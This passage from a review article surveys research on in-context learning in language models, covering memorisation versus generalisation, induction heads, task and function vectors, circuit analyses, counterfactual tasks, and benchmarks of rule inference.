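These two boundaries help to settle an earlier disagreement over whether limited capacity explains the task-diversity threshold. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning* questioned that explanation, arguing that memorising and generalising circuits develop largely independently. According to Gibson and colleagues, a race between the circuits determines which ability appears first, and capacity determines whether generalising lasts. They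 also found that a task recognition head can generalise if its task vector is large enough and the training data contains enough chains, so finding one in a model doesn't prove that the model has only memorised its tasks.

### A balance between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and the fading without looking inside the network. They treat a transformer's predictions as a weighted average of those of a memorising predictor and a generalising one. The weights depend on how well each predictor fits the training data and how complex it is:

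log(odds of memorising) = γ × N^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here N is the number of training steps, L_G and L_M are the average errors of the generalising and memorising predictors on the training tasks, and K_G and K_M are their complexities. The complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that implements it, which the researchers estimated by compressing its code and data. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the transformer's predictions.

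The memorising predictor fits the training tasks better but has to store every one of them, so its complexity grows with their number. Early in training, N is small, the complexity term dominates, and the transformer generalises. As N grows, the better fit of the memorising predictor counts for more, and in-context learning on new tasks fades. The two predictors have equal weight when

N = [log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) ÷ (γ × (L_G − L_M))]^(1 ÷ (1−α))

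If α is 0.5, for example, doubling the quantity in brackets quadruples the training time before memorising takes over. Adding tasks increases the difference in complexity and can also reduce the difference in fit, because the memorising predictor becomes more like the generalising one. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicted that the training time before memorising takes over would grow faster than the number of tasks, and their experiments confirmed it.

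They tested the formula on linear regression, classification, and estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. With only three fitted constants for each type of problem, it accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on regression. Wider networks memorised more and behaved as though complexity mattered less. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that enlarging a small network raised its threshold.

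The two groups disagree about what happens with many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on more tasks than the threshold only moved closer to ridge regression, and training a small network for four times as long did not move the threshold. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw transformers drift slowly towards memorising even when the number of tasks was high. The drift may be too slow to notice in most training runs. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula assumes that only two predictors matter, and they fitted it to predictions on training tasks, not new ones.

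### From small models to web text

Ordinary text has most of the features that favoured in-context learning in these experiments. Its words are bursty and mostly rare, and many have several meanings. Web text also contains far more variety than any of the artificial datasets. Pretraining on text could therefore plausibly produce some ability to learn from context, even though nobody designed the data for that purpose.

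The thresholds range from about 94 Markov chains to more than 16,000 linear functions and change with the size of the network, the complexity of the tasks and the training method, so a threshold from one setting cannot be applied to another. There is no comparable count for web text, and Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how different the tasks in users' prompts are from those in the pretraining text. Because the threshold in regression was moderate, they suggest that models may be able to solve many language tasks quite unlike anything in that text, but regression alone cannot confirm this.

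It is just as hard to tell what the failures imply for language models, because researchers can easily add a line to a sine wave but have no agreed way to add translation to sentiment classification. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to bring their experiment closer to language modelling by turning the numbers into tokens, but the transformer barely learned the training task.

The possibility that in-context learning fades is a reason for caution when developers train small language models for a very long time on repeated data. Singh and colleagues used LLaMA's token embeddings to train new transformers on an artificial labelling task, so their test does not show that LLaMA models lose the ability. Their transformers were also trained repeatedly on the same few thousand items, whereas web text contains many names, terms and formats that appear only rarely.

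One model may also use different strategies for different tasks. For example, a language model could store how to classify film reviews, because that task is common, but still have to work out a rare code from the examples in its prompt. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) first described the stages that Gibson and colleagues later traced to circuits. It argues that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms and that perhaps no general claim about it holds in every setting.

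## What inside a language model does the learning?

Gibson and colleagues could trace memorising and generalising to separate circuits because their transformer had only two layers. Most language models have dozens of layers, and each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head is a copy of the attention calculation with its own queries, keys and values. To find out which heads matter, researchers ablate or patch them while the model processes a prompt. Ablating a head usually means replacing its output with an uninformative average, and patching it means inserting the output it produced on a different prompt. If the model's answer changes, the head was contributing to it.

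### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads, like the one in Gibson and colleagues' transformer, might account for most in-context learning in language models. In the text "plum river seven plum", for example, a head in an earlier layer marks "river" as following "plum". At the second "plum", the induction head finds that mark and copies "river" forward, which makes that word more probable as the next token.

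This works even if "plum river" never appeared in the training text. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where a model can't rely on memorised phrases.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. This advantage jumped early in training, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before the jump, models typically gave the right token at most 16% more probability at the later position, and afterwards about 49% more. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer transformers, which cannot chain two heads together, did not make the jump until the researchers built information about the previous token into each key. In small models made only of attention layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the advantage. The researchers acknowledged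 that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

A model cannot classify film reviews by literal copying, because a new review rarely repeats an old one. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the same heads also match tokens that are merely similar and complete the pattern by analogy.

### A task as a list of numbers

Other researchers looked for where a model stores what it learns from the demonstrations. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". They first replaced "Corn" with an irrelevant word, "Plum", and saved the model's internal state at the final arrow in an intermediate layer. They called this state, a list of numbers, the task vector. They then gave the model "Corn →" without demonstrations and replaced the arrow's state in the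 same layer with the task vector.

Across 18 simple tasks, including translation, plurals and capital cities, models given a task vector instead of demonstrations kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. With neither, they kept only 10–20%. The vector could also override demonstrations of another task. When LLaMA was given examples of "next letter of the alphabet" but the vector for "change to upper case", it produced the upper-case letter 77% of the time.

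Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the information to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output on correct demonstrations of a task. Then they gave the model demonstrations with shuffled labels, replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, they took the ten heads with the largest effect, out of 448, and summed their average outputs for each task to get what they called a function vector.

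| Model and prompt | Accuracy without the function vector | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no demonstrations | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled labels | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), no demonstrations | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), shuffled labels | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These averages cover six tasks and include only questions that the model could answer when given ten correct demonstrations. The function vector for antonyms also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words "When I think of x, I usually", GPT-J never produced the antonym of x without the vector, but did so 61% of the time with it.

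Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a reference in a computer program, which calls a function without containing its code. The vector lost its effect when they added it in the late layers, presumably because too few layers remained to carry out the task. On the Bayesian account, the vector could represent the model's belief about which task is active. The experiment is weaker support for lookup than it looks, because the models had surely met the tasks in pretraining, so it could hardly have found anything except retrieval. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. Such a sum might describe a new mapping or only point to one learned in pretraining.

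### Which heads matter for accuracy

Induction heads and the heads that produce function vectors were rival explanations of in-context learning until Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They scored every head in 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, on how strongly it behaved like each type. In seven models, the top 2% of heads on one score included none of the top 2% on the other, and in the remaining five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated, so ablating the strongest induction heads also removed some heads that helped produce function vectors.

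Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads and function-vector heads separately, each time sparing the top heads of the other type, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating the induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating the function-vector heads reduced accuracy greatly, and the difference between the two grew with model size.

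Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th, so this does not contradict their results. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. A copying mechanism can use the repeated names and phrases in a long passage, but it finds little to copy in a list of antonyms. The induction-head hypothesis therefore seems to explain how models use repetition in text, but not how they do most of the tasks people use demonstrations for.

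The two types may still be linked in how they develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads started as induction heads and gradually turned into function-vector heads, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suggest that learning to copy helps a model develop the more abstract mechanism.

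*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) divides attention heads by whether they contribute to recognizing the task or to learning it. The task-recognition heads attend mostly to the labels in the demonstrations, and the task-learning heads attend mostly to the new input. Some of the strongest induction heads also rank high among the task-recognition heads, so removing them damages task recognition too.

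### How a model learns "foo" and "bar"

Arbitrary labels are a better test than antonyms because the pairing of labels with classes is new to the model. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how three models with three to four billion weights each handle such labels, using up to 12 labelled sentences.

The models use the examples in the prompt as a lookup table from class to label. At each label, about twenty attention heads in the middle layers add information about the class of the preceding sentence, such as "complaint", so the label's position holds both the class and the label. When the model reaches the new sentence, it computes that sentence's class, and about ninety heads in later layers attend to labels with a matching class and copy them. Gao and Gao describe these later heads as induction heads that match a class instead of a token.

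They tested the two halves of the table separately. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt changed the answer, mainly through the values that the later heads read at the label positions. When they kept the labels but replaced one sentence with one from the other class, the effect passed mainly through the keys. Replacing it with a different sentence from the same class had almost no effect, so the later heads were using the class and not the wording.

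Two further groups of heads adjust the result. One detects whether any label has appeared twice, and the later heads make little use of the table until one has. The other makes the models less likely to predict the most recent label, which they favour without it.

In one test, the later heads in this circuit carried only about 60% of the effect of changing the class, and the study covers only two-class problems. Still, the study gives a concrete example of a model learning an association it could not have stored. The classes come from pretraining, as Li and colleagues' account of chained tasks would predict.

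A similar circuit can change a model's answers to sums. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave six models example sums whose answers were 1 too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. All six learned to add the extra 1 to some extent, and improved with more examples. In the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, early layers appear to compute the ordinary answer. Some attention heads then detect how the answer in the prompt differs from the ordinary one, and others carry that difference to the new sum.

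With 16 examples, Gemma answered 86% of the altered sums as intended. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six heads with the outputs those heads produced on a prompt of ordinary sums, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. No single head contained the whole "+1" operation. One made the next number up more probable, another made the next number down less probable, and a third made all larger digits more probable. They found the same mechanism in base 8 addition and in a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, so it isn't specific to adding 1.

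### More than memory, less than a symbolic algorithm

Olsson and colleagues described induction as a rule that applies whatever the tokens are. Niu and colleagues tested this with strings of random tokens, which a model cannot have memorised. In the simplest test, a pattern appeared once, and the model had to complete it when its opening appeared again later. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million weights got at least 93% right.

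Small changes made the task much harder. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights, completed 99.9% of patterns of one length, but only 70.7% when ten random tokens interrupted the pattern in both places. In another test, each example listed four words and then repeated the one in a fixed position. Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights got 99% right when the answer was the last word but 40% when it was the second, though a person would find the two rules about equally easy.

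Accuracy also fell when the patterns used rarer tokens. The researchers estimated rarity from each token's position in the model's vocabulary, where common tokens tend to come first. The effect of rarity weakened early in training, then stayed nearly constant, and was similar in models of all sizes. Niu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is more than memorisation but is not an independent symbolic algorithm, and that further scaling is unlikely to change this.

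The first half of the conclusion is secure, but the second depends on what counts as an algorithm. Models have seen rare tokens less often and may represent them less distinctly. If so, even a sound matching procedure would make more mistakes on them. The trouble with the second word of four is harder to reconcile with such a procedure. The prediction about scaling is an extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion weights.

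### From copying to applying a rule

A model can get a correct answer by copying a similar example or by working out the rule. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed prompts in which these methods give different answers. In one, a made-up word takes the ending "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The prompt shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and then asks for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings from the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Every prompt uses new words and endings.

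Of 17 models, six clearly favoured the copied answer, eight favoured the correct one, and three were in between.

| Model | Probability of the copied answer, compared only with the correct one | Correct answer ranked first of four | Correct answer written without choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 91% | 3% | 1% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 80% | 7% | 3% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 50% | 34% | 6% |
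| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 9% | 86% | 43% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 21% | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 93% |

Larger Qwen3 models did better than smaller ones, but the largest Pythia model did far worse than a Qwen3 model with a seventh as many weights. Differences in training therefore matter at least as much as size.

Yang and colleagues followed the seven-billion-weight OLMo-2 through pretraining. At several points, they blocked the model's attention either to the ending in the closest example or to the word in the question that called for a different ending. At first, the example had more influence on the answer. The word in the question came to have more influence between 336 and 630 billion tokens, but the model did not rank the correct answer first more often than chance until about 1.5 trillion. At about 3.6 trillion, it began to write a meaningful share of the correct forms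 without a list of choices. It could apply each ending separately long before then.

Not every model series followed this order. Of 16 model series with public checkpoints, 11 never reached the accuracy threshold. When the researchers replaced the word endings with short codes, OLMo-2 succeeded much earlier, at about 143 billion training tokens. The same rule can therefore be much easier for a model to apply in one notation than in another.

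The researchers then trained smaller models further to see what produces the ability. In one experiment, 3% of the additional text was artificial documents containing definitions of endings and questions about them. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion weights, mostly copied at first. It wrote 56% of the forms correctly within 50 million tokens, and nearly all of them by the end of the training. Natural passages that define a term and later use it did not have this effect. Suppressing the heads that favoured copying did not help a smaller model write the correct form either.

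Larger models trained on the artificial documents did not reliably improve on other tests of combining rules. Training SmolLM2 on a different set of exercises to follow made-up labels raised its accuracy by 17.6 percentage points on one dataset but did not change its performance on word endings. If pretraining had produced a single general learner, training on one kind of task would probably have helped more with the other.

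### A circuit that exists before the examples

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied an even simpler rule. Each example is three arbitrary words, the third of which repeats either the first ("lamp tree lamp") or the second ("lamp tree tree"). Earlier researchers had found a three-stage circuit for this task. The first group of heads converts words into something like variables, the second predicts which variable comes next, and the third retrieves the word that variable stands for.

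The two-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 reached 17% accuracy on the first pattern after one example and 99% after ten. Largely the same heads were responsible throughout, but their influence grew up to eightfold. Wessel patched the outputs of these heads from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt, which raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. Patching only the retrieval heads raised it to 67%, so the gain did not come only from inserting the answer.

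With no examples in the prompt, patching 16 of the model's 208 heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. The same two words led to either pattern, depending on which one the ten examples had followed. Accuracy reached 86% with a function vector, but only 13% when Wessel disabled the retrieval heads. The vector therefore supplies the rule, which the rest of the circuit has to apply.

Wessel concludes that examples strengthen a signal in a circuit that the weights already contain, instead of specifying a new computation. But when the weights are fixed, whatever processes the examples must already exist. This is equally true of the small transformers that learned to fit linear functions. The more informative result is that the model uses the same heads after one example as after ten, since it could have switched to different ones. The patching also gave the model information from examples, because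 the inserted outputs came from a run with ten examples.

### Stored task or stored learning procedure?

A circuit formed during pretraining could already encode a complete task, which the examples in the prompt only activate. It could also encode a learning procedure that gets the details of the task from the examples. The circuits in this section differ in how much of the task they get from the examples.

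| Circuit | Already in the weights | Supplied by the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for translation | The vocabulary and how to translate | Which task to do |
| Three-word patterns | The patterns and how to copy a word | Which pattern to follow |
| Altered sums | Addition and the ability to shift an answer | The shift |
| Arbitrary labels | Judging the class and matching it to a label | Which label goes with which class |
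| Induction head | Matching and copying | Which token follows which |

Wessel's circuit handles new combinations of words, so it is more than a list of phrases. But the examples only determine which of two patterns applies, and a model could store both. With arbitrary labels, storing every possibility is implausible, because 10,000 possible label words give about 100 million ways to name two classes. The same heads would handle all of them. In that sense the label circuit learns, though only by attaching new names to distinctions the model can already make.

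Telling the two possibilities apart requires giving a model mappings that pretraining could not have supplied and seeing where the circuit fails. Even then, accuracy can be misleading. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) gave four models with 24 to 72 billion weights 100 or 200 examples of an invented rule, such as one requiring several attributes to be high or low, and the examples ruled out every other rule in the family under study. The models often predicted new cases accurately but could not state the rule, typically because they included irrelevant attributes. A model may follow a rule it cannot put into words, as people do with grammar, or it may be using an approximation that works on most of the test cases.

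## Can language models learn mappings their training text did not contain?

Researchers cannot easily be sure that a task is new to a language model, because they cannot check it against all the training text, which companies often keep secret. They therefore generate functions at random, invent symbols, or change the rules of a familiar task.

These methods make it unlikely that a model has stored the answers, but the tasks still have familiar parts. In one of Gao and Gao's prompts, "kludom trolom blidom" has the label "quil" and "tratak grodak gridak" has the label "zorp". All the words are invented, so the model cannot have memorised the label for "grinom blorom skedom". But it can find the label by associating "-om" endings with "quil" and "-ak" endings with "zorp", and ordinary text gives a model plenty of practice with word endings. A new formula likewise consists of familiar operations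 such as addition and multiplication. Success on such tasks can show that a model learned a new combination from its prompt, but not that it learned the parts from the prompt.

### Fitting formulas to numbers

Garg and colleagues' transformers could fit new functions, but they had been trained only on that task. In *From Words to Numbers* (2024), Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues gave similar problems to 12 ordinary language models. Each prompt listed input numbers with their outputs, followed by a new input. In one test, the output depended linearly on one of three inputs, and the models saw 50 examples.

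| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Gradient boosting and random forests are poorly suited to this problem because they combine decision trees, which approximate a sloping line with a series of steps. Linear regression assumes a linear relationship, and Claude 3 Opus performed nearly as well with no mention in the prompt that the relationship was linear.

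The researchers also wrote new formulas, in case the models had seen data from well-known ones. One was a rising line with waves in it:

y = x + 10 sin(5πx ÷ 100) + 10 cos(6πx ÷ 100)

Eight of the ten most accurate methods on this function were language models, with Claude 3 Opus first. The models may not have found the formula. The function is smooth and has only one input, so estimating between neighbouring examples would also work well.

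Language models performed poorly when the outputs came from neural networks with random weights, although they generally still did better than simple methods such as predicting the average of the earlier outputs. Garg and colleagues' transformer could learn random networks after training on millions of them. Language models therefore seem better prepared for the kinds of formulas people write down than for arbitrary functions, as expected if their prior over tasks comes from text.

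### Hundreds or thousands of examples

Kossen and colleagues found that predictions on flipped labels stopped improving before they matched those on ordinary labels, but their models accepted only fairly short prompts. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts thousands of examples in a prompt. With enough examples, its accuracy on flipped sentiment labels approached its accuracy on ordinary ones. The short prompts therefore probably explain at least part of the earlier plateau.

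More examples can help without teaching the model a general rule. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that accuracy kept rising with thousands of demonstrations on many datasets with many possible labels. The gains did not come from the model processing many examples together. Choosing the examples most similar to each question worked very well in short prompts, though its advantage shrank as prompts grew. A long prompt may therefore help mainly because it is more likely to contain a relevant example to copy from.

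This explanation works less well for problems that need several steps. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) put up to 128 worked solutions in a prompt, mostly to mathematics problems. Ordinary models became erratic and often got worse with more examples. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, generally improved. On geometry, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights scored 66.2% with 16 examples and 73.1% with 128, while writing 24% less reasoning. With 128 examples and reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8%.

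When Chung and colleagues selected the examples most similar to each question, accuracy rose on sorting bank customers' queries but fell on the mathematics problems. Two geometry questions can look alike but need different methods. The researchers concluded that the models were learning procedures from the examples instead of matching patterns. The results are evidence against simple copying, but the models had already seen school mathematics in pretraining, so the examples may only have helped them choose among methods they already knew.

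### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, which has no digit 9, 7 + 2 gives 0 and a carry of 1, so the sum is 100. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks in this way and tested GPT-4 and three other models on them. Other tasks included writing programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The researchers also checked whether the models understood each change, for example by asking which number follows another in base 9.

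The models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the originals. On addition, some fell from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding the change could not explain most of its errors. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use often, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap, but it remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16.

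Wu and colleagues concluded that the models combined some general ability with procedures specific to the usual version of each task. Performance on the original and altered versions tended to rise and fall together, which supports the claim of general ability. They acknowledged that the altered versions may be inherently harder, in which case the tests could understate that ability. For example, a musician asked for a note from a tune in an unfamiliar key may recall it in the usual key and then need an extra step to convert it. The tests could also overstate general ability, because the web contains some text about base 9 and rearranged chess pieces.

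These prompts stated the new rule, so they mainly tested whether models could apply it. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) makes this point about base 9, where a model never has to infer anything hidden. The paper also compares math word problems in which a model only has to work out the consequences of a stated change with problems in which it must first infer an unstated quantity. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on the first kind and 68.6% on the second, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights scored 95.1% and 82.2%.

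Applying a stated rule can still be difficult when it contradicts something the model learned well in training. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models with three and seven billion weights trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. When made-up rules replaced real ones, the smaller model's score fell from 64.2% to 36.0% and the larger model's fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. The models tended to return to the real rule while reasoning. But small models do not always fail this way. The larger Qwen3 model in Yang and colleagues' experiment usually combined newly defined word endings correctly. GPT-4's errors in base 9 therefore do not reliably predict what later models can do.

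### A formal definition of learning

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* is one of the largest studies of the question, with 1.89 million predictions from each of four models. It takes its definition of learning from computer scientist Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of "probably approximately correct" learning. The definition allows for some errors and some bad luck. For example, it might require a learner to label at least 90% of new inputs correctly in at least 95% of attempts, with a fresh set of examples each time.

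The definition does not specify how the learner works or where it stores what it has learned, so De Wynter argues that a language model with fixed weights can qualify as a learner. The examples in the prompt serve as its training data, and what it has learned is how it labels a new input after reading them. Experiments are needed to establish whether real models keep their errors low enough.

In the usual version of the definition, the new inputs come from the same source as the examples. De Wynter also requires the errors to stay low when the sources differ. This is a stricter requirement, though the paper presents it as a change of wording. A child who learned to read from printed books and could not read handwriting would meet the usual definition but not de Wynter's.

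Neither version distinguishes learning a task from recognising it. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, used a similar definition and proved that in-context learning can meet it efficiently if the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks. They concluded that the model is then mostly identifying the task. A model could therefore satisfy the formal definition just by recognising tasks from its pretraining text.

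De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks about strings, graphs, mazes and vending machines. Programs generated the data, which contained little natural language. Eight of the tasks had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. De Wynter also deliberately mislabelled 5% of the entries, so a model that had learned a task should score about 95%. A much higher score would have suggested that the model had memorised the answers.

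The table gives the range of the four models' best scores, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. For five of the tasks, de Wynter also trained conventional methods such as decision trees.

| Task | Language models | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 95–96% | 87% |
| Does a path visit every point of a graph once? | 85–93% | Not tested |
| Is a vending machine's final balance right? | 78–94% | 84% |
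| Does a string have an even number of zeros? | 76–90% | 95% |
| Do these moves join two parts of a path through a maze? | 72–83% | Not tested |
| Do these operations on a stack of symbols give this result? | 66–92% | 72% |
| Do these moves solve a maze? | 60–70% | Not tested |
| Is one string the reverse of another? | 54–77% | 72% |
| What is the vending machine's final balance? | 15–20% | Not tested |

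Each side had an advantage in this comparison. The conventional methods could use 2,000 training examples, while the language models had at most 100 but could also draw on what they had learned in pretraining. The table also shows each model's best score across several kinds of prompt. De Wynter found that the conventional methods beat the language models' average performance in about half the tasks where both were tested.

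#### More examples

Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples and was highest with 50 to 100, far more than many earlier studies had used. When the prompt contained examples but no instructions, average accuracy at joining two parts of a maze path rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. Some of this improvement was not in the task itself, because De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors, and a model can also learn the format from the examples. Counting these errors is also why accuracy on a yes-or-no question could be as low as 9%.

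The vending machine's balance was an exception, since extra examples hardly helped. The models scored 94% on average at finding "abcabb" and 63% at checking maze solutions, although a simple machine that reads its input once can do either. De Wynter takes such differences as evidence against a general learner. But two tasks that need the same kind of machine can still differ in how hard they are to learn from examples.

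#### Changes in wording

When De Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy was very low at first, but with enough examples it nearly matched accuracy with proper instructions on most tasks. This is good evidence that the models were using the examples, because the random words contained no information about the task. Scrambling the worked reasoning inside the examples reduced accuracy far more, to an average of 23%.

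GPT-4o did as well or better, on average, when all the examples had the answer "no", even though a model cannot learn to tell "yes" cases from "no" cases by seeing only "no" cases. But its average score with ordinary examples was only 43% to 58%, depending on the kind of prompt, and always answering "no" would score about 50% on the yes-or-no tasks. These averages are too close to guessing to show how much the labels mattered.

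#### Inputs unlike the examples

To test whether the models had learned a general rule, de Wynter generated new inputs using probabilities increasingly different from those behind the examples. Accuracy fell as the difference grew. Lines fitted to the scores had an average slope of −1.4 when the prompt told the models to reason step by step and −0.4 when it contained only examples. The effect of step-by-step reasoning varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.9. De Wynter concluded that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one, because models pick up statistical regularities in the examples instead of the underlying rule.

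The shifted inputs were often harder as well as different. In the reversal task, where accuracy fell most, the average string length grew from 86 characters to 567. A model that had learned the rule perfectly might still make mistakes on strings that long, especially since most prompts made the models answer without any working. The results are therefore weaker evidence of a failure to learn the rule than they appear.

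De Wynter also ran five of the tasks on a small Qwen2 model with random weights, which produced gibberish and scored zero however many examples it was given. The trained version scored 61.6% on counting zeros and 73.5% on finding "abcabb" after 20 examples. Pretraining was necessary even for tasks that used almost no language. De Wynter expects reasoning models, which the study did not include, to do better but still have trouble with complex tasks and unfamiliar inputs.

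### Structures that models encode but do not use

A model might also extract the right information from its prompt and then fail to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with words arranged on a hidden grid. The model reads only a long list of words produced by moving at random from one square to a neighbouring one, so "lamp river seven" means that "river" is next to both "lamp" and "seven". The researchers assigned words to squares at random, so neither the words' meanings nor the training text could reveal the layout.

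Earlier research had shown that a model's internal states come to reflect such a grid, with the states for neighbouring words becoming more similar. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2, which have 4 to 27 billion weights. When the models continued the list, they reliably chose a neighbouring word. When the list was part of a user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, accuracy dropped sharply, although the internal states reflected the grid just as well.

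In a harder task, the prompt gave the list and then up to ten examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it. The four models did poorly, scoring at most about 40% on a four-by-four grid. Some of them scored above 75% when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, so learning the rule from examples was not their main difficulty. The models' internal representations of the words reflected the grid less clearly in the examples than in the original list.

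Lepori and colleagues then tested four reasoning models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did reasonably well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The researchers located the problem through further tests of the Gemini models.

| What the Gemini models had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Learn the rule when given every word's coordinates | Near-perfect |
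| Describe the hidden grid after reading the list | Good, but not perfect |
| Work out the grid from the list, then learn and apply the rule | Very poor |

The second test was lenient: a model passed if it mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it put the words in the wrong squares. The models could therefore infer a rule when they were shown the layout, but could not reliably reconstruct the layout and work with it. Hints about the layout improved their scores. The reasoning models' better results on lines show some progress over the smaller models, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer generations.

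### Inferring a rule and acting on it

In June 2026, Zheng, Misra and colleagues tested somewhat newer models with a text adventure called Hero's Journey. The player has to defeat a guardian, and the right weapon depends on the guardian's class and role according to a rule the game never states. The player first reads accounts of earlier adventures. These might show that rangers require a colossal weapon and berserkers a grey one, so a guardian who is both requires a colossal grey weapon. In other tasks, the unstated rule determines which extra actions to take and in what order. In all eight tasks, the accounts contain enough information to work out the rule.

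A player could also win by trying every option, so the researchers gave less credit for later attempts. If trying everything would take n attempts and the player succeeds on attempt t, the credit is

(n ÷ t − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

With nine options, a model scores 1 for succeeding on the first attempt, 0.44 on the second, and 0 on the ninth. Separately, the researchers asked each model to state the rule and had another model grade the answer.

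Seven people beat the strongest of the six models by an average of 13% on the efficiency score and 30% on stating the rule. The human figures are rough because the group was small and attempted only one version of each task. The models included GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, which are smaller and cheaper than the leading models of their generation, so the gap may be narrower for the best models.

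To test whether the models were inferring the rules, Zheng and colleagues varied how much of the necessary evidence the accounts contained. In four of the tasks, the scores of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B rose until the accounts contained just enough evidence to identify the rule and then levelled off, as they should if the models were inferring it. In a task where the guardian's class determined whether its role affected the weapon's size or its colour, scores peaked while the evidence was still incomplete and then fell. These scores tracked the chance that copying a weapon from the accounts would give the right answer, which suggests that the models were copying.

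Replacing the names in the game with invented ones made little difference, so the difficulty did not come from unfamiliar words. GPT-5.4-mini could often work out what to do but made mistakes in carrying it out. When it only had to name the right weapon, its accuracy was 0.10 higher than its efficiency score in the game, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the tasks about extra actions, the difference was 0.27. The scoring cannot explain these differences, because the game gave partial credit for later attempts, while a direct answer had to be right the first time. Qwen3.5, with 27 billion weights, scored 0.20 higher at naming weapons than at playing, but on the tasks about extra actions it scored 0.11 higher in the game, where it could try again after a wrong guess.

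## Can a model learn a language or a rulebook from its prompt?

Players of Hero's Journey have to infer its rules from accounts of earlier adventures. Outside games, people often learn a complicated system from a text that states the rules, such as a grammar, a legal code or a product manual. Such a text can also go in a language model's prompt. If the subject was absent from pretraining, correct answers about it are evidence that the model learned something from the text.

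### A language from one book

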